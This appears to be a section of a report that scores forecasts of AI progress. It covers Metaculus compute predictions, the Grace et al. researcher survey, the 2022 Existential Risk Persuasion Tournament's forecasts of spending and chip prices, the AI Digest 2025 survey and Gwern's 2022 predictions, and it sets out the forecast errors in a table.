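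A fair test of the effect of size needs two models of different sizes that one developer trained by the same methods. Among the large releases of 2026, DeepSeek's V4 models come closest to this, and the larger one performed better. No published experiment has reached the range of 100 trillion parameters, so it remains untested whether size would help enough to justify a network that large.

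## Surveys and forecasting tournaments with scored answers

People tend to remember the predictions that came true. Surveys and forecasting tournaments are less affected by this, because the organisers fix the questions and record everyone's answers before the outcome is known. Many people answer the same question, and they usually give probabilities, which are harder to reinterpret later than a remark in an interview. Few of these forecasts concern AI hardware or spending, but when the forecasters were wrong, they had mostly expected too little, whereas the chip makers had expected too much.

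### Scoring a numerical forecast

On the forecasting site Metaculus, 43 people predicted how much compute the largest AI training run up to a given date would use. Their median was 16,980 petaflop-days, and they put half of the probability between 7,718 and 37,330. The median was too high by a factor of 1.26, as the actual figure was 13,500, nearly four times GPT-3's compute.

The error factor ignores how sure the forecasters were, but the logarithmic score takes this into account. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the right answer, and a score closer to zero is better. For a quantity like compute, we can use the probability of a result within about 10% of the true one. The Metaculus figures fit a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which puts about 6.4% of the probability that close to 13,500:

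$$\ln 0.064 \approx -2.7$$

Now imagine a more confident forecaster with almost the same median, who puts half of the probability between 14,000 and 21,000.

| Result (petaflop-days) | Metaculus: probability near it | Score | Confident forecaster: probability near it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,500 (actual) | 6.4% | −2.7 | 18% | −1.7 |
| 50,000 (hypothetical) | 4.2% | −3.2 | 0.05% | −7.5 |

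The confident forecaster scores better on the actual result but would have scored far worse if the result had been 50,000. Under this rule, people maximise their expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. A single result is weak evidence of skill, so organisers average the scores over many questions.

### What AI researchers thought drove progress

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) ran the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. They offered $50 and described the subject only vaguely, so that people with strong views about AI's future would not be especially likely to reply. They got 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses (15%).

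For one question, respondents estimated how much less AI would have progressed over the previous decade if only half as much of some input had been available. The five inputs were the fall in the cost of computing, researcher effort, work on training datasets, funding, and progress in algorithms. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed AI the most, and halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress the least. But their estimates for the five inputs were fairly similar, which Grace and colleagues take as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the main cause of AI progress.

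The answers are hard to interpret because far more people than expected answered 0% or 100%, and the researchers suspect that some misunderstood the question. Someone who answers 100% for computing costs is claiming that AI would have made no progress in ten years if the cost of computing had fallen half as fast.

Nobody can score these answers, because that would require rerunning the decade with more expensive chips. Companies might have compensated by spending more, or researchers by working harder on efficiency. The inputs also depend on one another. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the best algorithms help mainly at large scale, slower hardware progress would also have made those algorithms less valuable. The survey is therefore evidence of what researchers believe about hardware, but it cannot show whether they are right.

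Forecasts with dates can be scored, but in this survey they depended heavily on the wording. Respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Some named the year by which they saw a 50% chance of this, and their answers implied a wait of 17 years. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, which implied 34 years. The combined forecast was 2047, but it was 2116 when the question was about all occupations instead of all tasks.

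Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast for all tasks moved 13 years earlier. But in the version of their paper published in 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that for 15 of the 18 tasks in their 2016 survey, more recent respondents expected success later than the 2016 respondents had.

### Spending and chip prices in the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who had strong records in earlier forecasting contests. They worked in teams, exchanged written arguments and could revise their answers until the end of October.

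Superforecasters and experts forecast spending on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, a post Hadshar wrote with the institute, gives medians for 2024 of $35 million for superforecasters and $60 million for experts. The expert median covers all experts, including specialists in other risks, because only five to seven AI specialists answered questions like this one.

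The largest known run when Epoch AI made its 2030 projection, in 2024, had taken about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On H100s at 40% utilisation, that is

$$\frac{5 \times 10^{25}}{9.89 \times 10^{14} \times 0.4 \times 3{,}600} \approx 3.5 \times 10^{7}\ \text{chip-hours}$$

or about $105 million at $3 an hour. By this rough estimate the superforecasters' error factor is 0.33 and the experts' 0.57.

Hadshar cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-4 had cost $50 million to train by August 2022. If that is right, the superforecasters' figure for 2024 was already too low when they submitted it, although OpenAI did not announce GPT-4 until March 2023.

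Their long-term forecasts look worse. In a companion post, *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar calculates that the superforecasters expected spending to double only every 8.4 years between 2024 and 2050. That would bring spending on the largest training run to about $300 million in 2050. At $3 per chip-hour, Grok 4's estimated compute would have cost about $1 billion in 2025.

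Some teams sensibly argued for low spending on the grounds that a shortage of text could lead to smaller models, that algorithms would improve, and that training runs longer than a few months seemed unwise. Leading models became smaller for a while, and algorithms improved, but developers used the savings to train better models instead of cutting their budgets. Other teams were closer to the truth in arguing that competition between rich companies, and the value of AI itself, would raise spending. Experts' initial forecasts of spending in 2030 were well above those of the superforecasters, but the experts lowered them after discussion, which probably made them less accurate.

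The participants also forecast the lowest retail price of computing on a widely used processor. Hadshar converts the superforecasters' median for 2024 to 7 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 model of AI timelines used similar inputs, had forecast 3.8 × 10¹⁸ for 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the actual figure had passed both by 2023. This suggests that the superforecasters' median was too low by a factor of more than five, but the comparison is uneven because Cotra had allowed for discounts that make chips two to three times cheaper for big companies. Some participants also used old price data, so they predicted future prices higher than those already available.

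Superforecasters expected the price of computing to halve every 4.1 years until 2050. Epoch AI's figure for recent growth in performance per dollar, 1.49-fold a year, implies that the price halves every 1.7 years. That figure includes gains from shorter number formats, which the forecasters had no reason to count, so the comparison overstates their error.

These inputs have a large effect on forecasts of capability. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model uses scaling laws, spending and algorithmic progress to estimate when AI will be able to transform the economy. The median date is 2036 with Epoch AI's own inputs, which continue historical trends, and 2065 with the superforecasters' inputs. Hadshar finds that slower growth in spending is the largest cause of the difference. The superforecasters themselves gave such a transformation only a 3.75% chance by 2070, so they presumably rejected the model's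 other assumptions as well.

### What the institute found in 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to the outcomes on four measures of AI progress.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
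|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For a yes-or-no question, a common alternative to the logarithmic score is the Brier score, the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1. Lower is better, and always saying 50% earns 0.25. Treating the gold medal as such a question, the superforecasters get

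$$(1 - 0.023)^2 \approx 0.95$$

and the experts about 0.84. Both are close to the worst possible score of 1.

AI experts did better on these four measures, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. The forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Their low forecasts for AI therefore seem to come from something specific to AI, perhaps its unusually fast growth.

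### Later panels and public forecasts

The institute has since started a standing panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), that surveys computer scientists, economists, other specialists and members of the public every month. The panel does not yet seem to have any resolved questions on compute or hardware.

Some of the panel's questions will be hard to score. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gives a 23% chance that progress by 2030 will be "rapid", meaning that AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any software engineer, compresses years of research into days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer. If AI achieves only two of these, people will disagree about whether the scenario came true. One reader has already argued that the institute misreported the answers to this question.

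Metaculus offers cleaner results. On the question *What will the most expensive AI training run be in the following years*, the median forecast for one resolved year was $127.7 million and the result was $178 million, an error factor of 0.72 (forecast divided by result). The result fell within the forecasters' middle range of $60 million to $214 million. Only 17 people took part. Metaculus lets people update their forecasts until a question closes, so the final median may draw on much more recent information than the 2022 tournament's participants had.

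In a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, 421 people made forecasts for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them as mostly junior, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts were very close on two benchmarks. The median was 40% for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and the result was 40.7%. For RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, the median was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. The medians were slightly too high for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, and too low for computer use and cybersecurity.

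Their revenue forecasts were less accurate. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey's baseline of $4.7 billion was out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct baseline of $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion. Even people who expected extremely rapid progress in AI underestimated how much customers would pay for it. Revenue matters for hardware because it helps companies pay for larger training runs.

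### Gwern's forecast of 2022

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who argued early that larger networks would keep improving, published *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* on GPT-3's second anniversary in 2022. It contains a long list of predictions for the next two years. Another Reddit user posted a review of them on 4 October 2024, and Gwern has since added his own verdicts to the text.

The prediction most relevant to network size was that "parameter scaling halts". Gwern expected Google's PaLM to remain the largest dense language model while developers trained models of about that size on much more text. This has held up well. No developer has disclosed a larger dense model, and Llama 3.1 405B, released two months after the forecast's two years ended, was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, twice Chinchilla's ratio. Huang and Feldman had predicted 100 trillion parameters only a year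 before Gwern's forecast, but he had read the Chinchilla results, which did not exist when they spoke. His success may therefore owe as much to timing as to judgement.

His record on sparse models is mixed. He wrote that they might finally become useful, and they did. He also doubted that a router sending tokens to separate experts was the right design. He concluded in a later note that he had been right to doubt it, because newer models use many small experts and a part that is always active. That verdict seems generous, since Kimi K3 still has a router that sends each token to separate experts.

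He says his most important mistake was expecting large companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. ChatGPT appeared six months later, and its popularity pushed them to do so. A separate review, *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far*, similarly finds that another detailed forecast's technical claims were generally more accurate than its claims about society, and that it underestimated what AI would be able to do.

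Gwern gave almost no probabilities, so a reviewer cannot calculate a Brier score. Some of his statements could hardly turn out wrong, such as the one that a planned successor to one DeepMind model "may or may not" generalise remarkably. The proportion he got right therefore depends on which sentences the reviewer counts as predictions.

### How large the errors were

| Quantity | Forecasters | Median forecast | Result | Error factor |
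|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar, 2024 | superforecasters | 7 × 10¹⁷ | above 3.8 × 10¹⁸ (estimate) | below 0.2 |
| Cost of largest run, 2024 | superforecasters | $35 million | about $105 million (estimate) | 0.33 |
| Cost of largest run, 2024 | all experts | $60 million | about $105 million (estimate) | 0.57 |
| Cost of largest run, one resolved year | Metaculus | $127.7 million | $178 million | 0.72 |
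| Compute of largest run, one resolved date | Metaculus | 16,980 petaflop-days | 13,500 petaflop-days | 1.26 |
| AI company revenue, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.53 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 62% | 82% | 0.76 |
| OSWorld (computer use), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 60% | 72.6% | 0.83 |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 88% | 80.9% | 1.09 |

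Most of these forecasts were too low, but the company heads' forecasts were 4 to 250 times too high. The largest errors were in forecasts of prices and spending. Benchmark errors look smaller partly because a score cannot exceed 100% and because the AI Digest forecasters forecast only a year ahead. None of these surveys or tournaments produced a scored forecast of parameter counts, so Gwern's prediction about PaLM is the only one here about network size.

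The results in these rows are also related, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent results would. The cost of a training run depends on its compute and on the price of computing, so one very large run can affect several answers. Ruan and colleagues found that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so a single surprise about AI progress can make forecasts for many benchmarks wrong at once. Nearly all the resolved questions also come from 2022 to 2025, when investment in AI was rising unusually fast.

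In the tournament, individual experts and superforecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the Forecasting Research Institute found only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The institute notes that the rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

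Extrapolating the trend in AI spending gives a better prediction than the forecasters made from one starting cost and a much worse one from another. After the tournament, Epoch AI published an estimate that the cost of the largest training runs had grown about 3.1-fold a year from 2009 to 2022. Some teams believed that costs had been stable at around $10 million. Continuing the trend from that figure gives about $116 million at the end of 2024, close to the rough estimate of $105 million. Starting from GPT-4's estimated $50 million in August 2022 gives over $700 million, about seven times that estimate. A forecaster using the trend would still have needed to know the cost of the largest run at the time, and in 2022 OpenAI had not yet announced GPT-4.
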